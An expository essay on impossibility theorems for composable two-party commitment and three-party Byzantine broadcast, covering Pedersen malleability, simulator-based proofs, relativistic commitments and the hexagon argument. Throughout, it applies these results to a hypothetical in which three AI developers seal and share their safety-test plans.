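# Impossibility results for two-party commitment and three-party broadcast, and what they imply for safety-testing agreements among AI developers

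## Commitment, broadcast and composable security

Commitment and broadcast are two basic tasks in cryptography. A commitment lets one party fix a value, keep it secret, and reveal it later without being able to change it. A broadcast lets one party send a message to several others so that they all receive the same one, even if the sender wants to give them different ones. Cryptographers build auctions, contract signing and many larger protocols from commitments, and engineers who run replicated databases and blockchains need broadcast to keep their machines consistent. But two parties with only a channel between them cannot build a commitment that stays secure in every context, and three parties with only pairwise channels cannot build a reliable broadcast if one of them may cheat.

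These theorems could matter to AI developers that want to hold each other to safety tests. Suppose three developers, A, B and C, agree to fix their test plans before a training run and report the results afterwards, so that none of them can quietly drop the tests its model fails. Each developer would like to keep its plan private until training is over, since a leaked test can end up in somebody's training data. Each also wants to know that the other two hold the same version of everyone's plan. They therefore need to commit to their plans and broadcast the commitments. Nobody appears to have published an application of the two theorems to AI developers, so this example is an inference from work that cryptographers did with other uses in mind.

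### Commitment

*Universally Composable Commitments* (Canetti and Fischlin, 2001) compares a commitment to a sealed envelope. In the commitment stage, the committer hands the receiver an envelope with a value inside. In the opening stage, the committer helps the receiver open it. The commitment is hiding if the receiver learns nothing about the value before the opening, and binding if the committer cannot open it to a different value. *Efficient and Non-Interactive Non-Malleable Commitment*, by Di Crescenzo, Katz and colleagues, defines hiding for a single bit to mean that no efficient receiver can guess the bit with probability significantly better than 1/2.

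In everyday speech, a developer that "commits" to running certain tests is promising to run them. A cryptographic commitment does nothing to enforce that promise. The envelope fixes the contents of the plan, but Developer A can still ignore the plan or refuse to open the envelope.

A salted hash of the test plan is about the simplest commitment there is. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a document of any length into a string of 256 bits, the digest, and anyone who runs the function on the same document gets the same digest. Developer A writes its plan P, picks 256 random bits r (the salt), and computes

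c = H(r ‖ P),

where ‖ means that one string follows the other. A sends c to B, which completes the commitment stage. After the training run A sends r and P. B computes the hash again and accepts the plan if the result equals c.

Binding depends on collisions being hard to find. To open c to another plan, A would need a salt r′ and a different plan P′ with H(r′ ‖ P′) = c. Such pairs exist because there are far more possible documents than digests, but A has to find one. Even if A can choose both plans before sending anything, a blind search for two inputs with the same 256-bit digest takes about 2^128 attempts. A flaw in the hash function's design could make the search much shorter.

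The salt keeps B from working out the plan from its digest. Suppose B knows the whole plan except the score at which A will count a test as failed, which is a whole percentage. Without a salt, B can hash all 101 possible plans and see which digest matches. With the salt, B would also have to guess 256 random bits. The hardness of finding collisions does not guarantee hiding, since a function could resist collisions and still leak part of its input. The usual argument for hiding treats the hash as a perfectly random function. Dwork and Naor, in *Non-Malleability*, call that a drastic simplification, and cryptographers disagree about how much such arguments prove.

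No scheme can make both properties absolute. If even a receiver with unlimited computing power can learn nothing from c, then c must be consistent with every possible plan, and a committer with unlimited computing power could find an opening for any of them. Designers therefore let at least one of the properties depend on a problem that nobody can solve in a reasonable time.

### Broadcast

The salted hash ties A to one plan only with respect to B. Developer A can send c to B and the digest of a more lenient plan to C, and both commitments will be valid. If the model later fails the stricter plan, A can open the lenient one and accuse B of lying about what it received.

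Broadcast is the task that would prevent this. Roughgarden (2021), in *Foundations of Blockchains Lecture #2*, defines it by three conditions on a protocol with one known sender:

- Termination: every honest party eventually stops with some output.
- Agreement: all honest parties stop with the same output, whether or not the sender is honest.
- Validity: if the sender is honest, that output is the value the sender started with.

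The difficulty is in satisfying termination, agreement and validity together. Termination and agreement alone are trivial, as Roughgarden notes, because everyone can ignore the sender and output a fixed default value. Termination and validity alone are just as easy, because everyone can output whatever the sender told them. In the example, A sends its digest to B and C, and both file what they receive, which breaks agreement if A sends them different digests.

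The problem got its usual name from Lamport, Shostak and Pease (1982), who described it as a story about a commanding general and his lieutenants. All loyal lieutenants must obey the same order, and if the commander is loyal, it must be the order he sent. A disloyal general represents a dishonest party, which may deviate from the protocol in any way, including by conspiring with other dishonest parties. "Honest" here means following the protocol, whatever the party's motives, so a well-meaning developer whose mail server malfunctions counts as dishonest for the purposes of the theorem. According to Roughgarden, researchers in the 1980s allowed for arbitrary deviations largely because they had no good model of buggy software.

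Validity puts no condition on a dishonest sender. If A broadcasts a digest of a plan it does not intend to follow, the broadcast still succeeds as long as B and C hold the same digest.

The three conditions suit a setting in which every message arrives within a known delay, so a party can learn something from not receiving one. Where messages can take arbitrarily long, Nayak and Abraham (2019), in *What is Consensus?*, replace termination with a weaker condition called totality. It requires that if one honest party decides on a value, all honest parties eventually do. The version with a known delay seems the natural one for three companies that can allow a day for each message.

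### Why security in isolation is not enough

Hiding and binding, as defined so far, are properties of a single protocol run in isolation. Cryptographers call this stand-alone security. Developers A, B and C would never run a protocol in isolation, because each commits to its own plan at roughly the same time, in full view of the others.

Imagine that each plan includes the number of hours that outside experts will spend trying to make the model misbehave, and that governments look kindly on the developer with the most hours. B would like to promise one hour more than A. It cannot read A's sealed number. It may not need to. Canetti, in *Security and Composition of Cryptographic Protocols*, a tutorial from 2006, works through the attack for a well-known scheme due to Pedersen. The scheme uses two public elements, g and h, of a group in which nobody can feasibly recover an exponent. To commit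 to a number x, A picks a random r and sends

c = g^x · h^r.

To open, A reveals x and r, and the receiver checks the equation. Hiding is absolute, because the random factor h^r makes every value of c equally likely. Now B takes A's commitment and multiplies it by g:

c′ = c · g = g^(x+1) · h^r.

B sends c′ as its own commitment without knowing what value it has committed to. Once A opens with x and r, B opens with x + 1 and r, and the equation holds, so B has outbid A by exactly one hour. Neither hiding nor binding has failed, because nobody learned A's number early and nobody opened a commitment to two different values. The attack depends on B opening after A, but one party has to open last.

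Dolev, Dwork and Naor named the missing property non-malleability in *Non-malleable cryptography*. A commitment is non-malleable if seeing it does not help anyone commit to a related value. *Efficient Non-Malleable Commitment Schemes* (Fischlin and Fischlin, 2009) reports that most known schemes provably lack this property.

The salted hash has the same weakness in a cruder form. B can send A's digest as its own, wait for A to open, and then open with the same salt and plan, thereby submitting a complete test plan without designing any tests. With SHA-256, B can also commit to "A's plan, plus one more test" without having seen A's plan. SHA-256 processes its input block by block, and the digest is its entire internal state after the last block. Anyone who has the digest and knows the input's length can therefore compute the digest of the same input followed by a few bytes of padding and extra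 text. Newer functions such as SHA-3 do not allow this. Against plain copying, Fischlin and Fischlin mention a simple remedy, which is to include the sender's identity in the committed message. If every plan must begin with its author's name, the plan B copied will begin with A's name.

Copying also spoils joint random choices. Dwork and Naor describe a coin flip in which Alice and Bob each seal a random bit, and the result is 0 if the bits match and 1 if they differ. If Bob can copy Alice's sealed bit, the result is always 0, even though Bob never learns the bit. Developers drawing lots to choose which of two secret test sets to run would face the same problem.

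Patching a scheme to resist this kind of attack protects it only against copies of itself, and B can use a different scheme. Canetti gives a simple example. B announces its own commitment protocol, in which a party commits to x by running A's protocol on x − 1. B then copies A's commitment unchanged, and when A opens it to x, the same opening counts as x + 1 under B's rules. Including the committer's name in the commitment does not help if B's rules ignore the name. B could also use this attack on people who have never heard of A's protocol, which makes it hard to detect.

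A second failure, called selective opening, concerns hiding. Suppose A seals 200 test questions in separate envelopes, and B picks 100 of them for A to open as a spot check. The ordinary definition of hiding does not guarantee that the other 100 stay secret, because it covers an envelope that stays shut, whereas here B chooses which ones to open after seeing all 200 sealed envelopes, and the questions may be related. Canetti and Fischlin cite this case as a sign of how little anyone could prove from the basic definitions about commitments used together.

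Experts have missed gaps of this kind. *Categorical Composable Cryptography* (Broadbent and Karvonen, 2022) describes the case of quantum key distribution, a method for agreeing on a secret key by sending quantum signals. Physicists proposed it in the 1980s, and the first security proofs against attackers with unlimited computing power followed about a decade later. Researchers later noticed that the definition behind those proofs did not guarantee security once somebody used the key, because a leak of one part could compromise the rest.

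### Composable security

A protocol has composable security if it stays secure when run alongside, or inside, any other protocols. *Universally Composable Security* (Canetti, 2001) defines this by comparing the protocol with a perfect version of the same task and requiring that nobody can tell the two apart. This avoids ruling out possible attacks one by one, which would never finish.

The perfect version, called the ideal functionality, is an imagined trusted party that does the task correctly. In Canetti and Fischlin's specification for commitment, the committer sends the functionality a bit b for a certain receiver. The functionality records b and sends the receiver a receipt showing that a commitment exists, without including b. It ignores any further commitments from the committer. When the committer asks it to open, it sends b to the receiver and halts. Committing to a longer value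 requires one copy of the functionality per bit, each with its own session number.

Hiding holds because the receipt does not contain b, and binding holds because the functionality keeps the first value it gets. The functionality also provides the non-malleability that Pedersen's scheme lacked. B has to give the trusted party an actual value, so it cannot commit to "whatever A said, plus one". The functionality opens a commitment only when the committer asks, so even an ideal commitment does not force A to reveal its plan.

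No such trusted party exists, so we need to define when a real protocol is as good as the ideal one. *How To Simulate It* (Lindell, 2017) explains the idea with encryption. It requires that whatever an eavesdropper can work out with the encrypted message, it could also have worked out without it. This is easier to define than "learns nothing", since the eavesdropper may already know a good deal about the message. The proof consists of a simulator, a program that turns any attack on the real protocol into a harmless one on the ideal functionality. This shows that the real protocol allows an attacker to do nothing that the ideal one does not.

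Canetti and Fischlin explain that the simulator for a commitment must do two things. If the committer is dishonest, the simulator must extract the committed value from the committer's messages alone, because the ideal functionality issues a receipt only after it receives a value. If the committer is honest, the simulator must produce a convincing fake commitment before it knows the value, and later open it to whatever the value turns out to be. The simulator therefore needs some advantage over the participants, because a receiver who could extract values would break hiding, and a committer who could open a commitment to more than one value would break binding.

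The last character is the environment, also called the distinguisher. It stands for everything outside the protocol: the other protocols that are running, the people who use the results, the rest of the world. It chooses the honest parties' inputs, reads their outputs and exchanges messages with the attacker throughout. At the end it outputs a single bit, its guess as to whether it has been watching the real protocol with a real attacker or the ideal functionality with a simulator. The protocol is secure if for every attacker there is a simulator such that, for every environment,

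| Pr[environment outputs 1 in the real run] − Pr[environment outputs 1 in the ideal run] |

is negligible. That means that the difference shrinks faster than 1/k^n for every fixed n as the security parameter k (roughly, the length of the keys) grows.

B's copied commitment fails this test. The environment picks A's number of hours at random between 1 and 100 and has A commit to it with Pedersen's scheme. It instructs B to multiply A's commitment by g and send the product to C as B's own commitment. It then has A and B open their commitments, and outputs 1 if B's number is A's plus one. In the real run, it always outputs 1. In the ideal run, the simulator, acting for B, must give the functionality a number while A's is still sealed. It can only guess, and it is right one time in a hundred. The probability that the environment outputs 1 differs by 99 percentage points between the two runs,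 so Pedersen's scheme is not composable, even though it is hiding and binding.

In older proofs, the simulator got its advantage from rewinding. It ran the attacker's program itself, so it could save the program's state, see what happened, then go back and try something else. The standard example is zero-knowledge proofs, which prove that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. Developer A might use one to show that its sealed plan includes every test that B and C asked for. In a typical protocol, the verifier, the party that checks the proof, repeatedly sends one of two challenges at random, and a prover who lacks the secret can prepare for either challenge but not both. The simulator also lacks the secret, so it guesses which challenge will come and prepares for that one. If the verifier's program sends the other, the simulator rewinds the program and tries again, needing two attempts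 per challenge on average.

The simulator cannot rewind the environment, because it does not run the environment's program and has no saved copy of its state. This hardly mattered under the stand-alone definition. As Canetti explains, the environment and the attacker exchanged information only at the start and at the end, so the simulator could replay everything in between any number of times. Under the composable definition, they may exchange information after every step. If B's next message to A depends on what C has just said on the telephone, the simulator cannot replay B's move without returning C to an earlier state.

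This strictness makes a strong theorem possible. If a protocol passes the test, it can replace the ideal functionality in any larger protocol, and the larger protocol will behave in essentially the same way, however many copies are running and whatever else is running alongside them. Developers could then design their agreement as though a trusted party held the committed values, and substitute the real commitment protocol afterwards.

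Whether a protocol can pass depends on what the parties have available. In the plain model they have only authenticated channels, so B can be sure that a message bearing A's name came from A and arrived unaltered, although others may have read it on the way. Set-up is anything trusted that exists before the protocol starts, such as a directory of everyone's public keys or a random string that all parties can read. Roughgarden points out that assuming set-up means assuming that somebody carried out a certain computation correctly beforehand, without specifying how.

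## Why two parties alone cannot build a composable commitment

A composable commitment requires a simulator that can read the committed value from a dishonest committer's messages. If such a program existed, a dishonest receiver could also run it and learn the secret value. Canetti and Fischlin used this observation to prove that, in the plain model, no two-party protocol is as secure as the ideal commitment functionality.

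The theorem has several conditions. Only two parties may send messages, so it does not cover protocols in which Developer C helps A and B. The channels are authenticated, though an attacker may delay messages. The attacker and the environment are limited to computations that finish in a reasonable time. Two honest parties must have a more than negligible chance of completing both stages. Prabhakaran and Rosulek point out in *Cryptographic Complexity of Multi-party Computation Problems* that without this last condition, a protocol that never sends anything would count as secure, because an attacker in the ideal world can also hold back every output forever.

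### Turning the simulator into an attack

Suppose A and B have a composable commitment protocol, and A uses it to seal one bit b, which is 1 if its test plan covers biological weapons and 0 if not. To keep the numbers simple, suppose also that honest runs always succeed. The proof uses two situations, one with a dishonest committer and one with a dishonest receiver.

In the first, the attacker controls A and only forwards messages between the environment and B. The environment picks b at random, keeps it secret, and runs the honest committer's program itself to commit to b. Once B has reported a receipt, the environment opens the commitment in the same way, and outputs 1 if B ends up with b. In the real run it always outputs 1, because B has in effect taken part in an honest commitment.

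In the ideal run, the simulator has to answer the environment's messages as B would. Before B can get a receipt, the simulator also has to give the trusted party the bit that B will see at the opening. That bit must be b almost every time, or the environment could tell the ideal run from the real one. The simulator has only the environment's messages to work from, which are exactly those of an honest committer, and it cannot rewind the environment to try different replies. So the simulator is a program that plays the receiver, talks to an honest committer once, and learns the sealed bit.

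In the second situation A is honest and B is not. The environment picks a random bit b and tells A to commit to it. B runs a copy of the simulator, feeds it A's messages, and sends the copy's answers back to A. When the copy tries to submit a bit to the trusted party, B reads the bit, since there is no trusted party to receive it. The bit equals b almost every time, because A's messages look the same to the copy as the environment's did. A never opens the commitment, and the environment outputs 1 if B's bit matches b.

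In the ideal version of this second situation, the attacker sees only a receipt that does not depend on b, so no simulator can name b more than half the time. The environment therefore outputs 1 with probability close to 1 in the real run and at most 1/2 in the ideal run. This difference is not negligible, so the protocol is not composable, which contradicts the assumption.

This is a proof by contradiction, and it does not give B a way to open everybody's commitments. With a salted hash, for example, nobody can read A's plan from the digest, so B has no simulator to run and the plan stays secret. The scheme fails in the first situation instead, because a committer can pass on a digest that somebody else computed. *Composable security in relativistic quantum cryptography* (Vilasini, Portmann and del Rio, 2017) describes this as a man-in-the-middle attack, in which a cheater is the receiver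 in one commitment and the committer in another. Authenticated channels do not stop the attack, because the cheater sends every message under its own name.

The proof also explains why commitments can satisfy the older, stand-alone definition. That definition lets a simulator extract the value by rewinding the committer's program. A dishonest B cannot rewind A's computers, so B cannot use a simulator that depends on rewinding. Canetti, Kushilevitz and Lindell (2005) point out in *On the Limitations of Universally Composable Two-Party Computation Without Set-Up Assumptions* that without rewinding, a set-up or an honest majority, the simulator has no advantage over a real participant. Their impossibility results rest on the same idea and hold unconditionally. In Canetti and Fischlin's proof, too, B needs only enough computing power to run the simulator, so a better hash function would not help.

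### The same result as a diagram

Broadbent and Karvonen prove a more general statement with pictures. Let r be any ideal functionality with one connection for A and one for B. If A and B can build r securely from a channel between them, then there is some process g such that

```
A ──[ r ]── B    =    A ──[ r ]──[ g ]──[ r ]── B
```

A single copy of r behaves exactly like two copies with g between them, where g takes B's place in the left copy and A's place in the right copy.

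The proof fits in a few lines. Let f_A and f_B be the programs that honest A and honest B run. A secure protocol has to satisfy three equations, one for each combination of honest and dishonest parties that matters:

```
both honest:    A ──[ f_A ]──[ f_B ]── B   =   A ──[ r ]── B
B dishonest:    A ──[ f_A ]──              =   A ──[ r ]──[ s_B ]──
A dishonest:         ──[ f_B ]── B         =   ──[ s_A ]──[ r ]── B
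```

The top line requires that the honest protocol do the job. In the middle line, B has thrown away its program and holds the bare end of the channel. Security means that B's view must be one that a simulator s_B could have produced with access to r alone. The bottom line is the same requirement for a dishonest A, with a simulator s_A. Now replace f_A and f_B in the top line with what the other two lines say they equal:

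```
A ──[ r ]── B    =    A ──[ r ]──[ s_B ]──[ s_A ]──[ r ]── B
```

The process g is the two simulators, connected to each other.

Joining them at their loose ends requires an assumption that category theorists call compact closure. In these diagrams each box has inputs and outputs, and compact closure lets us bend a wire so that an input serves as an output, then straighten it again without changing anything. The boxes are programs that can send and receive over the same connection, and the behaviour of the whole depends only on which ends connect to which. Broadbent and Karvonen do not consider this very restrictive, since many theoretical models of interactive computation have the property, including probabilistic and quantum ones. But the assumption leaves out time. If bending and straightening a wire changes nothing, messages must cross it without delay, and real channels have delays.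 Whether timing could make commitment possible is therefore a separate question, which Vilasini and colleagues answered.

To rule out commitment, let r be the ideal commitment functionality, and let the environment have A commit to a random bit b. With a single copy of r, B immediately gets a receipt. With two copies connected by g, the left copy sends its receipt to g, and B gets a receipt only if g commits to a bit in the right copy. Since g has received only a receipt when it commits, its bit matches b with probability at most 1/2. When A opens, g receives b but can no longer change its committed bit. B therefore sees the wrong bit at least half the time, and the environment can distinguish one copy from two.

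The simulator's two jobs, faking and extracting, conflict once the two simulators are connected, because s_A then has to extract a bit from a commitment that s_B made without a bit.

The equations above require perfect security, but cryptographers accept a small error. Suppose each of the three equations holds up to an error ε, meaning that any environment's probability of outputting 1 differs by at most ε between the two sides. The errors add up, so one copy of r and two copies joined by g can differ by at most 3ε. For commitment they differ by at least 1/2, so ε must be at least 1/6, whatever the key length.

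Canetti and Fischlin proved the result in a particular model of computers and networks, but it does not depend on that model. In *Abstract Cryptography*, Maurer and Renner (2011) proved a generalisation of it from algebraic equations about connected systems, without fixing a model of computation, communication or efficiency. The later diagrams make a similar argument easier to check.

### What else two parties cannot build

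The equation with g also applies to functionalities other than commitment. Prabhakaran and Rosulek call a functionality splittable if some go-between can sit between two copies of it without anyone noticing. They prove that two parties can build a functionality from a private channel if and only if it is splittable, at least when the functionality does not interact directly with an attacker and behaves the same whoever is dishonest. The argument above shows that any functionality the parties can build is splittable. To build a splittable functionality, each party runs its own copy, and the go-between's messages travel over the channel.

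This makes impossibility proofs very short, because one only has to ask what the go-between would do.

Coin flipping fails immediately because two copies flip independent coins that the go-between cannot influence, so A and B see different results half the time.

In oblivious transfer, A enters two bits and B learns one of them, without A finding out which. The go-between can learn only one of A's bits but has to enter two in the second copy, so it must guess the other. If A's bits and B's choice are random, half the time B chooses the bit that the go-between didn't learn, and the guess is wrong half the time. B therefore gets a wrong bit in at least a quarter of the runs.

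Zero-knowledge proofs fail for a similar reason. In the ideal version, the prover gives the trusted party a secret meant to prove the statement, and the verifier learns only whether it does. The go-between, acting as the verifier, learns that A has such a secret but must supply one itself to convince B. It can do that only if the secret is easy to find, which would make the proof unnecessary.

Prabhakaran and Rosulek show that no protocol can build an unsplittable functionality from any ordinary means of communication, whether public or private, authenticated or not. Replacing e-mail with an encrypted line, or meeting in a locked room, would not help A and B build one.

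Canetti and colleagues asked which calculations two parties can do together on private inputs. Suppose A and B have each counted their model's dangerous answers and want to find out whose count is higher without revealing the counts. They cannot do this with composable security, because the result depends on both counts. When both parties get the same output and no randomness is involved, composable security is possible only if the output depends on just one party's input and that input can be efficiently worked out from the output.

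If only one party gets an output, a little more is possible. Suppose A and B each hold a bit that is 1 if their model failed a test, and only B learns whether at least one of them failed. B can enter 0 whatever its own result was, and the answer is then A's bit. Since even a trusted party could not protect A's result from B, A may as well send it to B directly, and that protocol is composable. For such functions with a limited set of possible inputs, Canetti and colleagues prove that a composable protocol exists only if the party with the output can choose an input that fully reveals the other's input. Prabhakaran and Rosulek later completed the classification for two-party functions, including random ones.

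So in most of these cases, two parties can compute a function together only if there is little to hide. Two parties with authenticated channels can still agree on a secret key, exchange confidential messages, sign documents and use public-key encryption, all with composable security. These tasks usually protect people against outsiders, whereas commitment has to protect A and B against each other, which is much harder without help.

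### Is the definition too strict?

One objection is that the environment is unrealistically powerful, because no rival developer can choose everyone's inputs, see everyone's outputs and conspire with the attacker at every step. Some protocols might be safe on any real network and fail only because the test is artificial.

Lindell (2003), in *General Composition and Universal Composability in Secure Multiparty Computation*, started from what people want, which is a protocol that stays secure while arbitrary other protocols run on the same network. If "secure" means that a simulator can reproduce anything an attacker achieves, this requirement is equivalent to a variant of the composable definition. Roughly, this is because an environment is a program, and one of the other protocols on the network could be running it.

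The variant changes only the order of the quantifiers. The original definition requires one simulator that works for all environments, whereas the variant allows a different simulator for each. The variant is a weaker requirement, but two-party commitment protocols still cannot meet it. Canetti and Fischlin's proof fixes one environment and requires a simulator only for that one, so it applies to the variant too.

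Agreeing to run only this protocol does not solve the problem for A and B if they run many copies of it at once. According to Canetti and colleagues, later work showed that security alongside many copies of the same protocol is equivalent to security alongside arbitrary protocols, so the impossibility results carry over. Three developers sealing hundreds of test questions separately would be in this situation.

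A version of the objection survives. Lindell's result applies to people who want a simulation-based guarantee alongside arbitrary protocols, and a developer could ask for less, such as non-malleability against copies of its own scheme. Cryptographers have responded to the impossibility results in part by looking for weaker definitions and different models in which secure protocols exist. The definition seems to capture its goal well, but whether A and B need to reach that goal seems to depend on what else they will be doing between committing and revealing.

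### Quantum messages and the speed of light

Several physicists have tried to base commitment on the laws of nature rather than on hard computational problems. In 1996 and 1997, Mayers and, independently, Lo and Chau showed that quantum messages alone are not enough, even for a protocol run once in isolation. If B's quantum system is the same whether A committed to 0 or to 1, A can change a commitment to 0 into a commitment to 1 by operating on its own system. In the same way, no ordinary commitment can be both absolutely hiding and absolutely binding.

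Adrian Kent proposed a way around this in 2012. In his protocol, the committer sends two agents to distant places. To change the bit, the agents would have to act jointly on both their systems, and no signal can travel between them fast enough. The commitment is secure against attackers with unlimited computing power, but it lasts only about as long as light needs to travel from one agent to the other. Light would take at most about 43 milliseconds to travel straight through the planet between two agents on Earth, while a training run can take months.

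Kent's protocol is also open to the man-in-the-middle attack. It satisfies only a weak form of binding, under which a party may commit to a bit without knowing what it is. Vilasini and colleagues show that no other design could fix this. Their framework gives every message a location in space and time, whereas the diagrams treat wires as instantaneous. They proved the impossibility for coin flipping first.

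Suppose A and B flip a coin by exchanging messages, while C and a fourth developer, D, flip another. The two results should be independent. But B and C can conspire to forward all messages between A and D, so that A is in effect flipping a coin with D and both flips give the same result. Vilasini and colleagues prove that something like this is possible for every protocol that consists only of messages, whether classical or quantum. This holds even if each side's agents share correlations stronger than quantum physics allows, provided that nobody can signal faster than light.

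Their theorem gives a lower bound on the error. Call a coin p-biased if a cheater can choose the outcome with probability p. Any protocol for producing a p-biased coin has an error of at least (1 − p)/6. A protocol by Manuel Blum turns any commitment into a coin with p = 1/2, so any commitment protocol has an error of at least 1/12. This bound is half the one that follows from the diagrams because the proof uses coin flipping, but it explicitly covers quantum messages and timing constraints based on the speed of light, as well as commitments that last only for a fixed time. It also holds if attackers have limited memory, which other researchers had assumed in designing commitment schemes.

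Timing does help if A and B have a trusted channel with a built-in delay, where A cannot change a message after sending it and B cannot read it before it arrives. A sends a random bit a through the channel. While a is in transit, B hands A a random bit b in person. Whether the two bits match decides the coin flip. The flip is perfectly fair because each party chose its bit before seeing the other's.

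A and B cannot build such a channel by exchanging messages, because it would also let them flip fair coins, which is also impossible. They also cannot combine several channels with short delays into one that keeps a message safe for longer. Physicists can prolong relativistic commitments by adding rounds of messages, but Vilasini and colleagues conclude that the prolonged commitments cannot be composable either. A developer that wants to keep a test plan sealed for months therefore seems to need to trust something besides physics.

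### What the theorem leaves standing

Two parties can still make commitments that are hiding and binding in the stand-alone sense. A scheme Moni Naor published in 1991, which Canetti and Fischlin use as the starting point for one of their own, works in the same setting where composable commitment is impossible. It uses a pseudorandom generator G, a function that stretches a short random seed into a longer string that nobody can feasibly tell from a truly random one. Here G turns n bits into 4n bits.

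1. The receiver picks a random string σ of 4n bits and sends it to the committer.
2. The committer picks a random seed s of n bits. To commit to 0 it sends G(s), and to commit to 1 it sends G(s) ⊕ σ, where ⊕ means flipping those bits of G(s) at which σ has a 1.
3. To open, the committer reveals the bit and the seed, and the receiver repeats the calculation.

The scheme is hiding because both kinds of message look random to the receiver. To break binding, a committer needs two seeds s₀ and s₁ with G(s₀) = G(s₁) ⊕ σ, or equivalently G(s₀) ⊕ G(s₁) = σ. There are 2^(2n) pairs of seeds, so at most 2^(2n) of the 2^(4n) strings σ that the receiver might pick allow cheating. With n = 128, the chance that the receiver picks one of them is at most 2^(−256). For any other σ, even a committer with unlimited computing power is bound.

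A and B can do this without a trusted third party, a shared random string, or special hardware. But the scheme is not composable, for the same reason that it is hiding. If the receiver cannot tell G(s) from G(s) ⊕ σ, neither can a simulator that has only the messages.

The same is true of the salted hash. If A sends B the digest of its test plan and opens it after the training run, the theorem does not imply that B can read the plan early or that A can swap it for another. The theorem also allows protection against particular attacks. Non-malleable commitments, for example, can work between two parties without any set-up, as long as the attacker uses only copies of the same scheme. The theorem matters when something else depends on the digest before A opens it, such as B's own commitment, a coin flip, or a proof about what A's plan contains. A and B can examine each such combination separately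 and may well find it safe, but they cannot get a guarantee that covers all combinations in advance unless they use something beyond the channel between them.

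## Why three parties cannot build broadcast from pairwise channels

Adding Developer C gives A and B something beyond the channel between them, but it also lets A send B and C the digests of different plans. Suppose 0 stands for the digest of a strict plan and 1 for the digest of a lenient one. B receives 0 from A and asks C what it received, and C answers 1. Either A sent different digests, or A sent 0 to both and C is lying to make A look dishonest.

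B gets the same messages in both cases but must act differently. If A is honest, validity requires B to output 0. If A is the liar, B must output whatever C outputs, and C faces the same problem, having received 1 from A and heard 0 from B. Roughgarden (2021) explains in *Foundations of Blockchains Lecture #3* that B can tell somebody is cheating but not who, since A and C could each be framing the other.

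Pease, Shostak and Lamport (1980) proved in *Reaching Agreement in the Presence of Faults* that no number of further messages can solve this problem. They were studying computers with redundant processors, which may have to agree on the time or a sensor's reading even if one of them is broken. According to the paper's page at Microsoft Research, people had generally assumed that a three-processor system could tolerate one broken processor. A majority vote among three works if the broken processor sends the other two the same wrong value, but not if it sends them different values.

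In their version of the problem, every processor has its own value, and all the working processors must end up with the same list of values. A, B and C need the same thing if each has a digest to announce, which amounts to one broadcast by each developer.

Three parties with only pairwise channels cannot guarantee termination, agreement and validity for a single broadcast if one of them may be dishonest. This theorem holds even if every message arrives on time, every receiver knows who sent it, and everybody knows who the participants are. It is in one respect more restrictive than the result about commitment, which does not rule out stand-alone security. Termination, agreement and validity are requirements on a single run in isolation, so A, B and C cannot avoid the problem by giving up composable security.

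### The hexagon argument

The story about B's confusion shows that one simple protocol fails, but a proof has to cover every possible protocol. Fischer, Lynch and Merritt found a short proof in 1986 that assumes nothing about the protocol except that people can run it. The version here follows Roughgarden's.

Suppose that some protocol works. It consists of three programs, one each for A, B and C. Each program needs connections to the other two parties, and A's program also needs the value to send. Now install each program on two computers and connect the six machines in a ring:

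```
A0 ── B0 ── C1
│            │
C0 ── B1 ── A1
```

A0 and A1 both run A's program, but A0 starts with the value 0 and A1 with the value 1. Every machine has the two connections that its program requires. B0, for instance, is connected to an A and a C, just as B would be in a real run. The only difference is that this A and C are not connected to each other, which B0 cannot detect.

Nobody designed the protocol for six machines, so its guarantees don't cover the ring as a whole. But the programs will still run and do something, and any two neighbours in the ring are in exactly the position of two honest parties facing a particular cheater, so the protocol's guarantees apply to each pair of neighbours.

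A0 and B0 correspond to a real run in which A and B are honest, A wants to send 0, and C is dishonest. C sets up the other four machines (C1, A1, B1 and C0) in its own data centre and connects them as in the ring. It sends B's messages to C1 and A's messages to C0, and passes the replies back. A and B then receive exactly the messages that A0 and B0 receive in the ring, so they act as A0 and B0 do. Since A is honest and sent 0, validity requires B to output 0. Therefore B0 outputs 0 in the ring.

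The same reasoning works for two other pairs:

| Cheater | Machines the cheater runs | Honest pair | What the protocol guarantees |
|---|---|---|---|
| C | C1, A1, B1, C0 | A0 and B0 | B0 outputs 0 (validity) |
| B | B1, C0, A0, B0 | A1 and C1 | C1 outputs 1 (validity) |
| A | A1, B1, C0, A0 | B0 and C1 | B0 and C1 output the same value (agreement) |

Termination ensures that B0 and C1 each output something. But all three rows describe the same ring, so B0 must output 0, C1 must output 1, and the two outputs must be equal. These requirements contradict each other, so no such protocol exists.

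B0 cannot tell whether C is framing A or A is sending two values, because it gets the same messages in both cases. C1 likewise cannot tell whether B is framing A or A is sending two values. A cleverer protocol would not help, because the cheater produces its lies by running the protocol's own programs. If the designers add a round in which everyone must justify its earlier messages, the simulated machines will produce those justifications too.

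The cheater also needs only enough computing power to run four honest participants at once, and does not have to break any codes. Katz (2021) notes in *Broadcast and Byzantine Agreement* that the result holds even if nobody can eavesdrop on the channels and the attacker has to choose which party to corrupt before the protocol starts.

### Proofs from the wiring alone

B1 and C0 do very little in this argument except fill the gap between A1 and A0. Katz leaves them out and connects the two copies of A directly:

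```
A0 ── B
│     │
A1 ── C
```

A0's cable for C now leads to A1, where it plugs into the socket meant for B. The two copies of A may well send each other nonsense. This does not matter, because a working protocol has to cope with a cheater who does the same. If C is the cheater, for example, it runs both C's program and A1, and the honest pair is A0 and B.

*Toward an Algebraic Theory of Systems* (Matt, Maurer and colleagues, 2018) turns this ring of four into a proof that does not rely on any notion of programs or messages. Its systems are boxes with connectors, and the two operations are placing two boxes side by side and joining two connectors. The proof treats two neighbouring boxes together as the attacker, then does the same with a different pair. This is valid only if the order in which the boxes are assembled does not affect how the whole system behaves.

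Matt and colleagues give an example that violates this seemingly trivial condition. Two inverters are connected in a loop, so that each outputs the opposite of the bit it receives from the other. The loop has two stable states, since either inverter can be the one that receives 0. If the rule for such cases is that the wire attached last carries a 0, the loop's behaviour depends on the order in which the wires were attached. Matt and colleagues prove that systems whose outputs depend only on earlier inputs do not have this problem. The impossibility therefore holds however the parties work inside and whatever they send each other, including analogue signals.

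Broadbent and Karvonen went further and derived an equation that any three-party functionality has to satisfy, in the same spirit as their result for two parties. Let r be an ideal functionality with one connection each for A, B and C. Suppose that the honest programs f_A, f_B and f_C build r out of pairwise channels, securely against any one dishonest party. Take the ring of four, with two copies of f_A. It has four connections to the outside world: one for each copy of A, one for B and one for C. Then there are simulators s_A, s_B and s_C such that

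```
ring of four  =  r with s_A attached at A's connection
              =  r with s_B attached at B's connection
              =  r with s_C attached at C's connection
```

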